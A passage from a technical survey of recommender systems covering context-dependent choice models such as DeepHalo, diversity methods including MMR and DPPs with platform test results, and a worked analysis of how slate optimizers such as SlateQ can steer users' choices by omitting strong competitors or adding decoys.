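Each Z(h) is a summary of the slate, averaged from the previous layer's lists, and φ is a small network whose only input is the item itself. The first layer therefore adds the effects of single companions. The second averages lists that already contain those effects, so it can add the effects of pairs, and each further layer allows one more companion in a joint effect. A model with only two layers cannot represent joint effects of three or more companions. Zhang and colleagues also have a variant that squares the lists between layers, and each squaring doubles the number of companions that can act together.

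One test of how much the higher terms (those for three or more companions) matter used 3,157 shopping trips in the San Francisco Bay Area, where people chose among up to eight ways of travelling. The measure was negative log-likelihood, the average of minus the log of the probability the model gave each actual choice, so lower is better. DeepHalo scored 1.5339 with terms for single companions and pairs, and 1.5331 with all terms. Both scores are for the data used to fit the models, where extra terms normally help. The tiny gain is therefore good evidence that this dataset doesn't need the higher terms, though a feed with thousands of items might.

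Zhang and colleagues ran larger comparisons on 275,609 Expedia bookings, from slates of up to 38 hotels, and on 81,086 trips in London. In their main results for new Expedia searches, MNL scored 2.624 and DeepHalo 2.526. This means the typical probability given to the booked hotel rose from 7.2 percent with MNL to 8.0 percent with DeepHalo. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Model | Use of companions | Expedia | London trips |
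|---|---|---|---|
| MNL | None | 2.625 | 0.864 |
| Ordinary neural network | None | 2.581 | 0.687 |
| Decomposed context logit | Average features | 2.562 | 0.699 |
| FATE | Learned summary | 2.555 | 0.662 |
| TCNet, a Transformer | Attention to all items | 2.534 | 0.658 |
| DeepHalo | Layered summaries | 2.529 | 0.641 |

The ordinary network scores each option separately, yet it achieves 46 percent of DeepHalo's improvement over MNL on Expedia and 79 percent on the London trips. That part of the improvement comes from using features more flexibly, not from slate effects. DeepHalo's lead over TCNet on Expedia is small, about twice the typical variation between DeepHalo's own runs.

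### What a better fit shows

The rest of the improvement shows that the other items on the slate help predict the choice. Changing those items might not change the choice, though, because choice set confounding can also improve the fit. Expedia selected the hotels for each search, so a slate full of cheap hotels may be a sign that the searcher wants a bargain.

Differences in taste among customers can have the same result. Zhang and colleagues test DeepHalo on an invented soft-drink market in which half of the customers want a cola, and nearly all of those prefer Pepsi to Coke. Coke and 7-Up each get 50 percent when they are the only choices. When Pepsi is added, Coke falls to 1 percent and 7-Up stays at 50. The relative context effect of Pepsi on Coke is therefore large, at −3.9, even though fixed preferences explain the whole pattern. DeepHalo recovers this effect, but the number alone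 can't show whether Pepsi changed anyone's opinion of Coke.

On the San Francisco shopping trips, a mixture of MNL models, which has no context effects for any individual, scored 1.558 on new data (lower is better), compared with 1.726 for MNL and 1.526 for DeepHalo. Allowing for mixed tastes alone therefore gave 84 percent of DeepHalo's improvement over MNL. The mixture also did slightly better than a model with a pull for each pair, which scored 1.569. *Discovering Context Effects* ranked the same two kinds of model in the opposite order on these data, which suggests the difference depends on how researchers fit them. Zhang and colleagues' test set is also small, at about 316 trips.

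Zhang and colleagues also removed every Expedia search that didn't end in a booking, so their model can predict which hotel people book if they book one, but not whether a different slate would make them leave without booking. A platform that wants to use such a model to design slates should test it on a randomized experiment. If replacing another item on the slate moves 2 percent of choices from B to A, the model should predict that change, and a good score on ordinary logs doesn't guarantee that it will. The experiment matters most when a system uses the model to optimize slates, since it may select slates unlike any in the logs.

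### Re-ranking models that read the whole list

Many industrial re-rankers also take in all the candidates before scoring any of them. Some use attention, as TCNet does. For each item, the network calculates how relevant every other item is, then updates the item's representation with a mixture of the others, weighted by relevance. After several rounds, it scores each item.

Attention-based models can represent decoys, substitutes and repeated themes without anyone specifying them in advance. But no part of the network corresponds to the effect of one companion on an item's score. The attention weights for an item must add up to 1, so each depends on the whole list. A large weight also doesn't show whether the companion raised or lowered the item's score. DeepHalo doesn't normalize the weights this way, because doing so mixes the effects of single companions with those of larger groups.

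Extracting the simple effects afterwards doesn't work well either. Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary network on artificial choices that depended only on single companions and pairs. The complete network scored 0.091 (lower is better), almost the same as the 0.092 for DeepHalo limited to pairs. When they kept only the network's terms for single companions and pairs, the score rose to 0.764, and adding the terms for three companions raised it to 1.643. The network had spread the simple effects across complicated terms that largely cancelled out, so its lower-order terms were misleading on their own.

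An engineer can replace one item in a list and see how the model's scores for the other items change. This measures the item's predicted effect on that list for that user. In a model that allows joint effects, this effect may change if another item on the list is replaced.

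## Building slates with variety and with items that go together

Decoys are meant to make an item look better by placing a worse one beside it. This use of slate effects is disputed, and evidence from live platforms suggests it is weak. Keeping near-duplicates from filling a slate and showing products that people use together are much less controversial.

### Why the highest-scoring items can make a poor slate

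Suppose a lunch app has room for two restaurants, and the user has a 60 percent chance of wanting noodles and a 40 percent chance of wanting pizza. Each restaurant has a 50 percent chance of suiting someone who wants its kind of food. A noodle bar therefore scores 30 percent and a pizzeria 20 percent, so an item-level model fills the slate with two noodle bars. If each noodle bar's appeal is independent of the other's, the chance that at least one suits the user is 75 percent if the user wants noodles, and 45 percent overall. With one noodle bar and one pizzeria, the overall chance is 50 percent.

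Variety helps here because it is uncertain what the user wants. If the chance that the user wants noodles rises to 90 percent, two noodle bars suit 67.5 percent of users, while the mixed slate still suits 50 percent. The two slates are equally good when the chance is two thirds. But if the noodle bars are near-duplicates, so that anyone who rejects one also rejects the other, the second adds nothing. Even at a 90 percent chance, two noodle bars then suit only 45 percent of users, compared with 50 percent for the mixed slate.

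The benefit in this example comes from differences in taste between people whom the app can't tell apart, not from any restaurant changing the appeal of another. MNL doesn't capture this benefit, because under it the slate most likely to get an order is always the one made up of the restaurants with the highest weights.

*Learning To Rank Diversely At Airbnb* (Haldar, Abdool and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in a large marketplace. Most Airbnb guests prefer cheaper listings, but in most cities about 20 percent of bookings account for half the total value. Ranking by booking probability gives every position to the listing the majority prefers, so cheap listings can fill the whole first page. Better personalization could solve this in theory, but Haldar and colleagues say Airbnb still struggles to identify the guests with minority tastes.

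### Scoring an item by what it adds

The simplest remedy is to build the slate one item at a time and lower the scores of items that resemble those already on it. Wang, Soldo and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Item Dissimilarities*, trace this approach to maximal marginal relevance, or MMR, which Carbonell and Goldstein proposed in 1998. At each step, MMR adds the item with the highest value of

λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the most similar item already chosen.

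Suppose items A, B and C have relevance scores of 1, 0.95 and 0.7. A and B have a similarity of 0.9, and A and C a similarity of 0.1. MMR picks A first. If λ is 0.5, B then scores 0.025 and C scores 0.30, so C gets the second slot. If λ is 0.8, B scores 0.58 and C scores 0.54, so B gets it. Engineers choose λ based on how much relevance they are willing to give up for variety.

A determinantal point process, or DPP, scores the set as a whole. For each pair of items, it multiplies their two qualities by their similarity, and it arranges the results in a square table. The score of a set is the determinant of its table. For two items with qualities q₁ and q₂ and similarity s, this is

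score = q₁² × q₂² × (1 − s²).

With the same numbers as before, A and B score 0.17, while A and C score 0.49. Each item can be pictured as an arrow whose length is its quality, and the more similar two items are, the smaller the angle between their arrows. The score is the square of the area the two arrows span, so two long arrows can still score close to zero if they are nearly parallel.

A DPP draws slates at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores. If the two pairs above were the only options, it would draw A and C 74 percent of the time. Many systems instead build a slate greedily, adding the item that raises the score most at each step. Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues (2025), in *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes*, point out that a greedy system shows every new user the same first slate, which limits what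 it can learn from their responses.

Pinterest used a DPP from 2021 until early 2025, when it switched to sliding spectrum decomposition. He, He and colleagues, who work on the home feed, describe the change in *Evolution of Multi-Objective Optimization at Pinterest Home Feed* (2026). The new method fills the feed from the top, using only a window of nearby items. It finds the main themes in that window and lowers the scores of items from themes that have already taken up a lot of space. This takes less computation than a DPP, so Pinterest could compare items by image and text as well as by how people engage with them.

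All these methods need a measure of similarity, and two items can be similar in ways that don't matter to the user. Wang and colleagues instead start from what the user might want. After filling the first slot, their system assumes the user has rejected that item and updates its estimate of what they want. In the lunch example, half of the people who want noodles would accept the first noodle bar. If the user rejects it, the chance that they want noodles falls from 60 to 43 percent. The second noodle bar now has a 21 percent chance of appealing and the pizzeria 29 percent, so the system puts the pizzeria in the second slot. The paper's simplified formulas cancel out if applied literally, leaving the estimate unchanged, so it is safer to use Bayes' rule directly, as here.

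Airbnb learns the penalty from searches in which the guest passed over the top listing and booked a lower one. Haldar and colleagues train a model on these searches to predict which listing the guest booked. The model subtracts a penalty from each listing's usual score, based on how the listing relates to the top one. The same penalty applies to listings further down, but each counts a third as much as the one before it because their effects overlap.

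### What happened in online tests

Wilhelm, Ramanathan and colleagues tested a determinantal point process (DPP) on YouTube's recommender, one of the largest, and reported substantial increases in short- and long-term user engagement (*Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes*, 2018).

Airbnb needed several attempts to add variety to its search results. According to Haldar and colleagues, rules that spread listings across categories of price, location or amenities mostly made the results worse, because a listing could rise for being in a rare price band even if it was worse in other respects. *Managing Diversity in Airbnb Search* (2020) reports neutral or slightly negative effects for a greedy ranker. It also reports that a ranker that spread listings across locations raised bookings from new users by 1 percent. Airbnb kept that ranker for more than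 two years.

Airbnb's learned penalty of 2022 raised bookings by 0.29 percent and their total value by 0.8 percent, so the average booking became about 0.5 percent more expensive. Almost all the extra bookings came from first-time users. Five-star ratings rose by 0.4 percent, which suggests that guests got better stays for the extra money. However, search became slower, with the median response time rising by 5.3 percent.

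*CAViaR* (2023) reports larger gains on Facebook Watch from a model that takes the surrounding videos into account. Engagement was 1.7 percent higher and the number of daily users 1.5 percent higher than with a system that scored videos separately.

More recent tests have found smaller effects on how many people use a service. Wang and colleagues ran a live test on YouTube of a system that balanced videos from creators the user had seen before with videos from creators they hadn't. *SWIM* (2026) tested a new way to choose among whole lists on the Chinese video app Kuaishou, where a generator proposes about 70 lists from 60 candidates and an evaluator picks one. *DEGR* (2026) tested a re-ranker on the home page of the Chinese retailer JD, with and without a constraint that encourages diversity in its exploration.

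| Platform | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Variety across two intents | Enjoyment +0.09%, daily users +0.05% |
| Kuaishou | New evaluator for whole lists | Time in app +0.351%, seven-day retention +0.048% |
| JD | New re-ranker without the diversity constraint | Click rate +0.72% |
| JD | New re-ranker with the diversity constraint | Click rate +1.22% |

These tests measure different things. Kuaishou already evaluated whole lists, so its gain comes from evaluating them better and doesn't show how much variety helps. JD's results come closer to testing variety, since the constraint accounts for the difference between its two versions. YouTube's measure of enjoyment combines time spent with survey answers and checks on content quality. A 0.05 percent increase in daily users is 500 people for every million, which matters at YouTube's size but would be hard to detect on a small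 platform.

The JD and Kuaishou tests each lasted a week, which may be too short. When Pinterest removed the variety step from its feed, people saved more items on the first day, so a team relying on a one-day test would probably remove the step. By the second week, people were saving fewer items than before. In a separate test, removing the DPP reduced time spent by more than 2 percent after the first week. He and colleagues add that a narrow feed produces narrow data, which trains the system to make the feed even narrower.

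### Variety that users don't want

The French government's pass Culture app gives young people credit to spend on books, cinema, concerts and other cultural activities. Ibrahim and colleagues tested a DPP on its home page for ten days, with about 400,000 users in three groups. One group saw the existing recommendations. For the other two, the DPP picked 60 varied items from 1,000 candidates, taking the user's tastes into account for one group and treating all candidates as equally good for the other.

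| Version | Click rate | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 0.54% | 3.13 |
| DPP with personal quality scores | 0.34% | 3.51 |
| DPP with equal quality scores | 0.29% | 3.59 |

The novelty score, which the team uses to report to the Ministry of Culture and others, gives each recommendation up to 6.5 points for differing from the user's past choices. For example, a new category earns 2.5 points and a new type of venue earns 2. Recommendations earn these points whether or not anyone clicks on them. The personalized DPP raised the score by 12 percent while clicks fell by 37 percent. If the items people clicked were as novel as the items they saw, the total novelty score of the clicked items fell by about 29 percent.

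The programme exists to broaden people's interests, so losing some clicks could be acceptable if people make lasting discoveries, but a ten-day test can't establish whether they did. The quality scores also seem to have had little influence on the DPP. In an offline test, the average match between user and item fell from 0.525 to 0.399 when the DPP used the scores and to 0.381 when it didn't. Ibrahim and colleagues plan to adjust the weight given to quality to recover some of the lost relevance.

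Counting the variety that people take up is more informative. Wang and colleagues measured how many topics people watched and whether people returned to creators they had just discovered, and both measures rose. *ConAlign* (2026) describes a test on Kuaishou of a method for correcting bias in the training data. The number of categories in which a user gave enough positive feedback over a week rose by 0.097 percent, and daily users rose by 0.069 percent. Because the method changes how the system scores items, this result supports broader recommendations more than it supports any particular way of building slates.

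A recommender can add too much variety. When Wang and colleagues increased the strength of their method, variety kept rising and relevance kept falling, but the gain in daily users peaked at a middle setting. At that setting, doubling a video's chance of meeting the user's intents raises its score by only about 1.4 percent, so variety mostly affects the choice between videos with similar scores. The best setting for the average user can still be wrong for many individuals. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) finds that people differ widely in how they respond to more novelty, and that overall averages hide these differences. Wang and colleagues found that a person's interest in new creators also varied over the day and tended to be higher in longer sessions.

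### Items that go together

In a DPP, one item can lower the value of adding another to the slate but can't raise it, because the factor 1 − s² is never greater than 1. Pasta and sauce therefore don't score higher for being useful together. To account for that, a system has to learn which products replace each other and which are used together.

Someone who looks at five phones and buys one was probably treating them as substitutes, while a phone and a charger bought together may be complements. In *Inferring Networks of Substitutable and Complementary Products*, McAuley, Pandey and Leskovec (2015) trained a model to predict both kinds of link. It relies mainly on review text, along with ratings, specifications, prices and brands. They evaluated it on 9 million Amazon products with 144 million reviews. Because the model uses information about the products, it can predict a link between two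 items that few people have bought together.

*Extracting Complements and Substitutes from Sales Data* (Tian, Lautz and colleagues, 2021) uses only basket data, comparing how often two products are bought together with how often that would happen by chance. If 10 percent of baskets contain pasta and 8 percent contain sauce, 0.8 percent would contain both by chance. A figure of 3 percent would suggest that they are complements. If two brands of pasta are each in 10 percent of baskets, 1 percent would contain both by chance. If only 0.2 percent do, the brands may be substitutes.

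How often people buy two items together can be a misleading sign of whether one can replace the other. Shoppers may rarely buy cat food and dog food together because most households have only one kind of pet, but neither food can replace the other. They may often buy two flavours of yoghurt together because they like a change, but if one sells out, many will take more of the other.

*SHOPPER* (Ruiz, Athey and Blei, 2017) models a customer filling a basket one item at a time, with each item's appeal depending partly on what is already in the basket. Pasta in the basket can make sauce more appealing and a second brand of pasta less so. Because each step is a single choice, the model doesn't need a separate number for every possible basket. Ruiz and colleagues designed it to predict how customers respond to promotions and price changes.

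A slate should show different items before and after a purchase. In an example from McAuley and colleagues, a shopper looking for a phone should see other phones, but once they have bought one, they should see batteries, cases or chargers. Variety matters at both stages. Before the purchase, showing five colours of one model takes up slots that could show different phones. Afterwards, a case, a charger and a pair of headphones are usually more useful than three cases, because the cases are complements to the phone but substitutes for one another. For products that run out, such as coffee, substitutes become relevant again after a few weeks.

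Bundles of items that go together may still sell rarely. *Scalable bundling via dense product embeddings* (2020) describes a two-month field experiment in which an online retailer showed 9,728 different bundles to 164,469 users. The bundles had 356,368 views and 503 purchases, or about one for every 700 views. At that rate, a platform needs a lot of traffic to find out which combinations sell.

### How many items to show

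Showing more items is another way to cover more of what a user might want, but it risks choice overload, in which a larger set makes people less likely to choose anything or less happy with their choice. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined data from 63 experimental conditions and 5,036 participants and found an average effect of virtually zero. Results varied considerably between studies, so larger sets may help in some settings and hurt in others.

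When the click rate per recommendation falls, an analyst could easily mistake diminishing returns for choice overload. *Exploring Choice Overload in Related-Article Recommendations in Digital Libraries* (2017) reports an online test in which people clicked 0.84 percent of recommendations when they saw one at a time and 0.49 percent when they saw two. But clicks per thousand slates rose from 8.4 to 9.8. It took 10 or 11 recommendations to double the clicks from a single one, and 15 produced about 2.5 times as many. Each extra item added little, but total clicks didn't fall. The clicks don't show whether longer slates made choosing harder or left people happier with what they found.

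However, Long and colleagues found in a field experiment that larger sets of recommendations could reduce purchases, partly by discouraging people from starting to search (summarized in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026). UCLA Anderson Review quotes the researchers' advice that retailers should test the size of a set before recommending more options.

The effort each item demands probably matters as much as the number of items. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reduced the size of its slates after people in a pilot study felt overwhelmed by six items, each with its own explanation. It also cites earlier findings that fewer recommendations make choosing easier and increase satisfaction. In contrast, *Let Me Think About It* (Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri, 2025) found that offering more charities increased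 donations and improved donors' experience. Removing near-duplicates may help in both situations, because people have fewer fine comparisons to make and still have every real alternative.

A short slate of good items can lead to a worse choice. Guo and colleagues show this in a theoretical model of a shopping assistant that recommends the two best products for each buyer. Suppose product A is worth $20 to a buyer and costs $10, B is worth $14 and costs $5, and C is worth $4 and costs $1. The buyer would gain $10 from A, $9 from B and $3 from C. In the model, price stands out when the better product offers less quality per dollar, as A does compared with B or C. If the buyer then counts only 70 percent of each product's quality, A seems to offer a gain of $4, less than B's $4.80 but more than C's $1.80.

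This buyer therefore buys A when a shop shows A and C. When the assistant correctly replaces C with B, the buyer chooses B and ends up $1 worse off. In the full model, sellers also adjust their prices. If the shop previously offered only A and C, the assistant makes consumers better off as a group, but some still lose in this way.

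## How a slate optimizer can gain by choosing a target's companions

The shopping assistant in the last example followed a rule to show the two best products, but it changed what a buyer chose when it replaced one product with another. A slate-level optimizer can make similar replacements because they raise the platform's objective. If a replacement makes people more likely to choose a target that hasn't changed, the optimizer is steering them.

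An optimizer can steer people toward a target by leaving out a strong competitor. This requires no decoy or other context effect, so it works even if people choose exactly as MNL predicts. A decoy offers a further gain if it works on real users and the system can learn its effect.

### How an optimizer values a slate

SlateQ, the method that Ie and colleagues developed for learning long-term values item by item, shows how companions enter the calculation. It values a slate as

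value(S) = Σ P(i | S) × q(i), with the sum running over every item in S and the outside option.

P(i | S) is the probability that the user chooses item i from slate S. The long-term value of that choice, q(i), is the engagement it produces immediately plus the engagement the system predicts from the user afterwards.

The system learns q(i) from experience. Suppose it estimates a video's long-term value at 10 minutes of viewing. A user watches the video for 5 minutes and then gets a new slate, which the system values at 8 minutes. The total is 13 minutes, ignoring any discount for later viewing, so the system raises its estimate slightly, perhaps to 10.3.

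A slate's value can be divided among its items if the user chooses at most one item from each slate and what happens afterwards depends only on that item. Ie and colleagues consider both assumptions realistic for YouTube, though they accept that an unclicked thumbnail might still make the user curious later.

SlateQ assumes that each person makes a single choice from the slate, but nothing else in particular about how people choose. In its model, an item's companions can affect the slate's value only by changing how likely each item is to be chosen. A system can raise that value by showing better items, or by picking companions that shift choices towards the most valuable items already on the slate.

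The assumption about what happens afterwards can also keep SlateQ from detecting harm caused by steering. If a poor companion makes the list look carelessly chosen, the user may come back less often. SlateQ would attribute the drop in visits to whatever the user chose rather than to the companion.

### Leaving out a strong competitor

Suppose a platform has two slots and three items to choose from: a target, a competitor and a filler that few users want. The platform gains 10 when a user chooses the target, perhaps because it earns a high commission. It gains 4 when the user chooses the competitor, 1 for the filler and 0 if the user chooses nothing. Users like the competitor best. The MNL weights are 1 for the target, 2 for the competitor, 0.1 for the filler and 1 for choosing nothing.

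| Slate | Target | Competitor | Filler | Nothing | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target and competitor | 25% | 50% | not shown | 25% | 4.5 |
| Target and filler | 47.6% | not shown | 4.8% | 47.6% | 4.8 |
| Competitor and filler | not shown | 64.5% | 3.2% | 32.3% | 2.6 |

The target and competitor together are worth (1 × 10 + 2 × 4) / 4, or 4.5. The target and filler are worth (1 × 10 + 0.1 × 1) / 2.1, or 4.8. An optimizer therefore replaces the competitor, the item users like best, with the filler, which raises the target's share from 25 to 48 percent.

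Users value the target the same as before. On both slates that contain it, they are as likely to choose it as to choose nothing, as IIA requires. Without the competitor, many users who would have chosen it settle for the target, but just as many choose nothing. The share who choose anything falls from 75 to 52 percent, which the platform accepts because each choice of the target is worth so much.

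Either companion takes some choices from the target, but the filler takes far fewer, so it makes the better slate. Each item's contribution is its value minus the best slate's value, 4.81, multiplied by the item's weight. The target contributes 1 × (10 − 4.81), or 5.19. The competitor would contribute 2 × (4 − 4.81), or −1.62, while the filler contributes 0.1 × (1 − 4.81), or −0.38.

If the platform could leave the slot empty, the target alone would be worth 5. If it has to fill the slot, an even less popular filler would be better. One with a weight of 0.01 would bring the slate's value to 4.98. The platform would gain by restoring the competitor only if a choice of it were worth more than about 4.6.

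Ie and colleagues give an example with the same result. One item has a weight of 2 and a value of 0.8, while two identical items each have a weight of 1 and a value of 1. The outside option has a weight of 1 and no value. The best slate of two contains the identical items and is worth 0.667. Replacing one of them with the first item, the most appealing of the three, lowers the slate's value to 0.65.

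### Which systems would drop the competitor

Whether a system drops the competitor depends on how it builds the slate. The simplest method, called top-k, multiplies each item's weight by its value and shows the items with the highest products. In the two-slot example, the products are 10 for the target, 8 for the competitor and 0.1 for the filler, so the competitor stays. Top-k does not account for how the items affect one another's chances of being chosen.

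A greedy method picks the best single item and then adds whichever companion gives the most valuable slate. Here it starts with the target, compares slate values of 4.5 and 4.8, and adds the filler, which is also what an exact search would choose. Because greedy selection starts with the most appealing item and never removes it, it can miss the best slate, as it does in the example with two identical items.

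Exact search is practical under MNL because, as Ie and colleagues show, the problem can be turned into a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem that can be solved efficiently. They also compared the three methods in a simulation where the system picked slates of 3 documents from 10 candidates. All three versions in the table learned long-term values the same way and differed only in how they built the slates for users.

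| Method for building slates | Engagement compared with random slates | Average quality of documents consumed |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | +6.2% | −0.49 |
| Greedy | +9.2% | −0.34 |
| Exact | +9.7% | −0.31 |

The simulated users had no context effects, so the extra gain from greedy and exact selection came from managing competition between documents. Greedy selection was no better than top-k for a system that considered only immediate engagement, probably because all documents had the same length, so which document a user chose did not affect immediate engagement.

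In this simulation, steering led users to better documents. Users could see a document's topic but not its quality, and their satisfaction depended entirely on quality. The system made sessions longer by leaving out appealing documents of low quality. The same calculation would favour a high-commission product if the objective were commission.

The live test of SlateQ on YouTube used top-k. For three weeks, a small fraction of users saw videos ranked partly by long-term value, and they engaged more than users of the existing system. The result shows that learning long-term values can increase engagement at that scale. But top-k would have kept the competitor in the example above, so the test isn't evidence that YouTube gained by removing strong competitors.

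### When the extra choices are worth less

The calculation also assumes that every choice of the target is worth 10. People who choose the target only because the competitor is missing may enjoy it less and use the platform less afterwards. Suppose the 25 percent who would have chosen it anyway are still worth 10 each, but the extra 23 percent are worth only 6. The slate with the filler is then worth 3.9, less than the 4.5 the platform would get by keeping the competitor.

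SlateQ can't represent this difference because it gives the target the same value on every slate. As it learns from the slate with the filler, it lowers the target's estimated value towards 8.1. Once the estimate falls below about 8.6, the slate with the competitor looks better and the system switches back to it. Now only the people who really like the target choose it, so the estimate rises towards 10 and the slate with the filler looks better again. A system that learned this way could keep switching between the two slates.

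A long-term objective therefore gives some protection against steering that disappoints people, depending on how long the system tracks them. In the YouTube test, the system counted each user's engagement only up to a fixed number of days, so any later loss would not have affected the estimates.

### Adding a decoy

Now suppose the platform has three slots and its catalogue also contains a decoy. The decoy has the same weight and value as the filler, but showing it with the target multiplies the target's weight by 1.5.

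| Slate | Target's share | Competitor's share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, competitor, filler | 24% | 49% | 4.4 |
| Target, competitor, decoy | 33% | 43% | 5.0 |
| Target, filler, decoy | 56% | not shown | 5.6 |

Replacing the filler with the decoy raises the slate's value from 4.4 to 5.0 and the target's share from 24 to 33 percent. An optimizer that could pick any three of the four items would drop the competitor instead of the filler, which raises the value to 5.6.

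An item-level model would score the decoy and the filler equally, since both have the same weight and value. A slate-level optimizer can learn that slates with the decoy earn more without modeling how the decoy makes another item look good. Its engineers may not know about the effect, because the decoy would appear in the logs as an ordinary item that people rarely choose.

By the standards used earlier for experiments, the platform would need only about 600 showings of each slate to detect the difference between 4.4 and 5.0. If the decoy multiplied the target's weight by only 1.02, the platform would need about 280,000 showings of each. The small effects in field studies suggest that 280,000 is more realistic, and most platforms would need even more because fewer of their sessions end in a choice than in this example.

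The gain also depends on how the decoy works. Suppose it divides the competitor's weight by 1.5 and doesn't change the target's. The ratio between the two items' shares changes by the same amount as before, but the slate's value rises only from 4.4 to 4.5, because some people who would have chosen the competitor now leave without choosing anything. If every choice were worth the same to the platform, this decoy would lower the slate's value, but a decoy that made the target more appealing would still raise it.

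### The promotion problem

These examples have so few items that anyone can compare all the slates. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Choice Set Optimization Under Discrete Choice Models of Group Decisions*, study how hard it is to find the right companions in general. In their promotion problem, a planner starts with a base set that includes the target and can add any number of items from a list. The planner wants as many people as possible to be more likely to choose the target than any other item in the base set.

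In the promotion problem, the planner can only add items. Under MNL, adding items can't raise the target's share relative to the competitor's, because IIA fixes the ratio between the two. This is consistent with the two-slot example, where the optimizer removed the competitor.

Tomlinson and Benson prove that the problem is NP-hard under three models with context effects, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the list grows. The models are a general form of nested logit, the context-dependent random utility model (CDM), and elimination by aspects, in which a person picks a feature, discards every option without it, and repeats until one option is left.

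Their proof for the CDM uses one person and a base set of three items. In one example, the target has a utility of 1, and its rivals W and Y have utilities of 12 and −12. The planner can add items with strengths of 3, 5, 8 and 9. The person never chooses these items, so they serve only as decoys. Each decoy raises the target's utility by the decoy's strength and Y's by twice that amount, but doesn't change W's.

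| Items added | Target's utility | W's utility | Y's utility | Favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 12 | −12 | W |
| 3 and 8 | 12 | 12 | 10 | Target and W tie |
| 3 and 9 | 13 | 12 | 12 | Target |
| 5 and 8 | 14 | 12 | 14 | Target and Y tie |

The strengths of the added items must total exactly 12, because the target doesn't overtake W with a lower total or stay ahead of Y with a higher one. The planner therefore has to find numbers in a list that add up to a given total, which is an NP-hard problem. Four items have 16 possible combinations, and 40 have about a trillion.

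The problem is much easier in some cases, such as when the base set contains only the target and one competitor and the added items affect everyone in the same way under the CDM. The planner can then judge each item separately, and the solution is to add every item that helps the target more than it helps the competitor.

The planner's problem becomes easy under nested logit when everyone groups the items in the same way. The planner can then reduce a competitor's share by adding items similar to it, as the blue bus did to the red one, although this can't raise the target's share. A similar strategy works under elimination by aspects if no added item shares features with both the target and a competitor.

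Personalization can also make a hard case easy. When several people see the same set, a companion that helps the target with one person may hurt it with another, but a recommender can show each person a different slate. For one person and one main competitor, the CDM version of the problem is always easy.

### What happened with real purchase data

Tomlinson and Benson tested the promotion problem on data on 97,009 Allstate insurance purchases. They grouped the policies into 24 types and fitted a CDM separately to homeowners and to everyone else. For each pair of policies, they tried to make the less popular one the favourite by adding any of the other 22.

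A search of all 4.2 million combinations found a solution for 252 of the 276 pairs, or 91 percent. A greedy method, which added one policy at a time as long as this improved the result, failed on 37 percent of those 252 pairs. It probably failed because promotion succeeds only when the target becomes the favourite. If that takes two companions, adding either one alone may not improve the result, so the greedy method stops. A platform that maximizes revenue has an easier task, because even a small shift in choices counts as an improvement.

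Tomlinson and Benson also developed a method that builds combinations one item at a time and keeps only one of any group with nearly the same effect. It solved all 252 cases when they set it to treat only fairly similar combinations as equivalent. With coarser settings, it checked far fewer combinations but failed on 2 to 26 pairs.

These results are the fitted models' predictions, and no customers saw the new sets. Choice set confounding may have exaggerated some of the effects in those models, and splitting customers by home ownership corrects for only a small part of it. The search could also add up to 22 policies, more than many platforms would show. The 91 percent success rate is therefore better evidence of how flexible the model is than of how easily an insurer could redirect its customers.

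### Why hardness gives little protection

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases as a problem grows, but slates are usually small. Suppose 500 candidates reach the final stage and the target and competitor already have slots. The system has 498 possible slates to compare if one slot is left, about 124,000 if two are left, and about 20 million if three are left. Checking 20 million slates for each user would be too slow, but one well-chosen companion may be enough to steer a choice.

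An optimizer can also gain from steering without finding the best possible slate, as long as it finds one better than the slate it would otherwise show. The evaluator in Kuaishou's re-ranking system, for example, compares only about 70 lists. If one of them happened to contain an effective decoy and the evaluator predicted the decoy's effect, the system could select that list without solving the promotion problem.

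The hardness results don't limit how often a system will find a moderately effective way to steer people. They would matter more to someone trying to prove that a system had found the most effective way.

### What a system needs to learn to steer

Both kinds of steering have five requirements, but leaving out a competitor is easier to learn than adding a decoy.

| Requirement | Leaving out a competitor | Adding a decoy |
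|---|---|---|
| A real effect | Items compete for the same choice | The decoy changes how appealing the target is relative to other options |
| A model that can represent it | MNL is enough | The model must allow companions to change an item's appeal, or learn the value of whole slates |
| Enough exploration | Each item appears often enough to estimate its weight and value | The system sees what happens when the decoy and target appear together, or learns from similar pairs |
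| Suitable items | Something that few people would choose instead of the target | Something that makes the target look better to users who notice it |
| A reward that pays for it | The target is worth enough more than the competitor | The change in choices is worth more than any sales it costs |

Items compete on almost any slate from which people choose one, and most catalogues contain plenty of dull items that could replace a strong competitor. Whether an optimizer drops a target's competitors therefore depends mainly on how it builds slates and how it is rewarded. If every choice is worth the same, an optimizer that relies on MNL has no reason to leave out a strong competitor.

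Decoys require much more exploration. If a platform filled a free slot at random from 1,000 items, it would need about 600,000 sessions to show a particular decoy 600 times. Most platforms explore far less, because random companions are usually worse than the ones the system would pick.

Old logs can help evaluate a new system only if they contain the combinations of items it would show. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) uses logs from one system to estimate how well another would perform, with weights similar to those that correct for choice set confounding. If the old system placed the decoy beside the target in one session in a thousand, and the new one always would, each of those sessions gets a weight of 1,000.

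A model that uses item features can predict the effect of pairs that do not appear in its training data. If a slightly worse version of a product helped the original in many training examples, the model might predict the same effect for a new product. The prediction may be wrong, but an optimizer can gain from a model that is only roughly right. Ie and colleagues tested SlateQ on simulated users who read each list from the top, although its design was based on users comparing all the items at once. SlateQ still raised engagement by 4.1 to 4.8 percent over random slates, compared with 2.3 percent for a system based only on immediate engagement.

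The reward also determines which kind of steering a system learns. Theocharous and colleagues compare two strategies for a carmaker's website. The site could offer a discount immediately, or show a finance offer and a servicing deal first and save the discount for a later visit. Suppose the immediate discount gets 10 clicks from 100 visitors who each come once, while the slower strategy gets 20 clicks from 100 visitors who each come four times. The slower strategy halves the click rate per visit, from 10 to 5 percent, but doubles the clicks per visitor. A system would therefore learn to offer the discount immediately if it maximizes clicks per visit, and to save it for later if it maximizes clicks per visitor.

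### Learners that steer people

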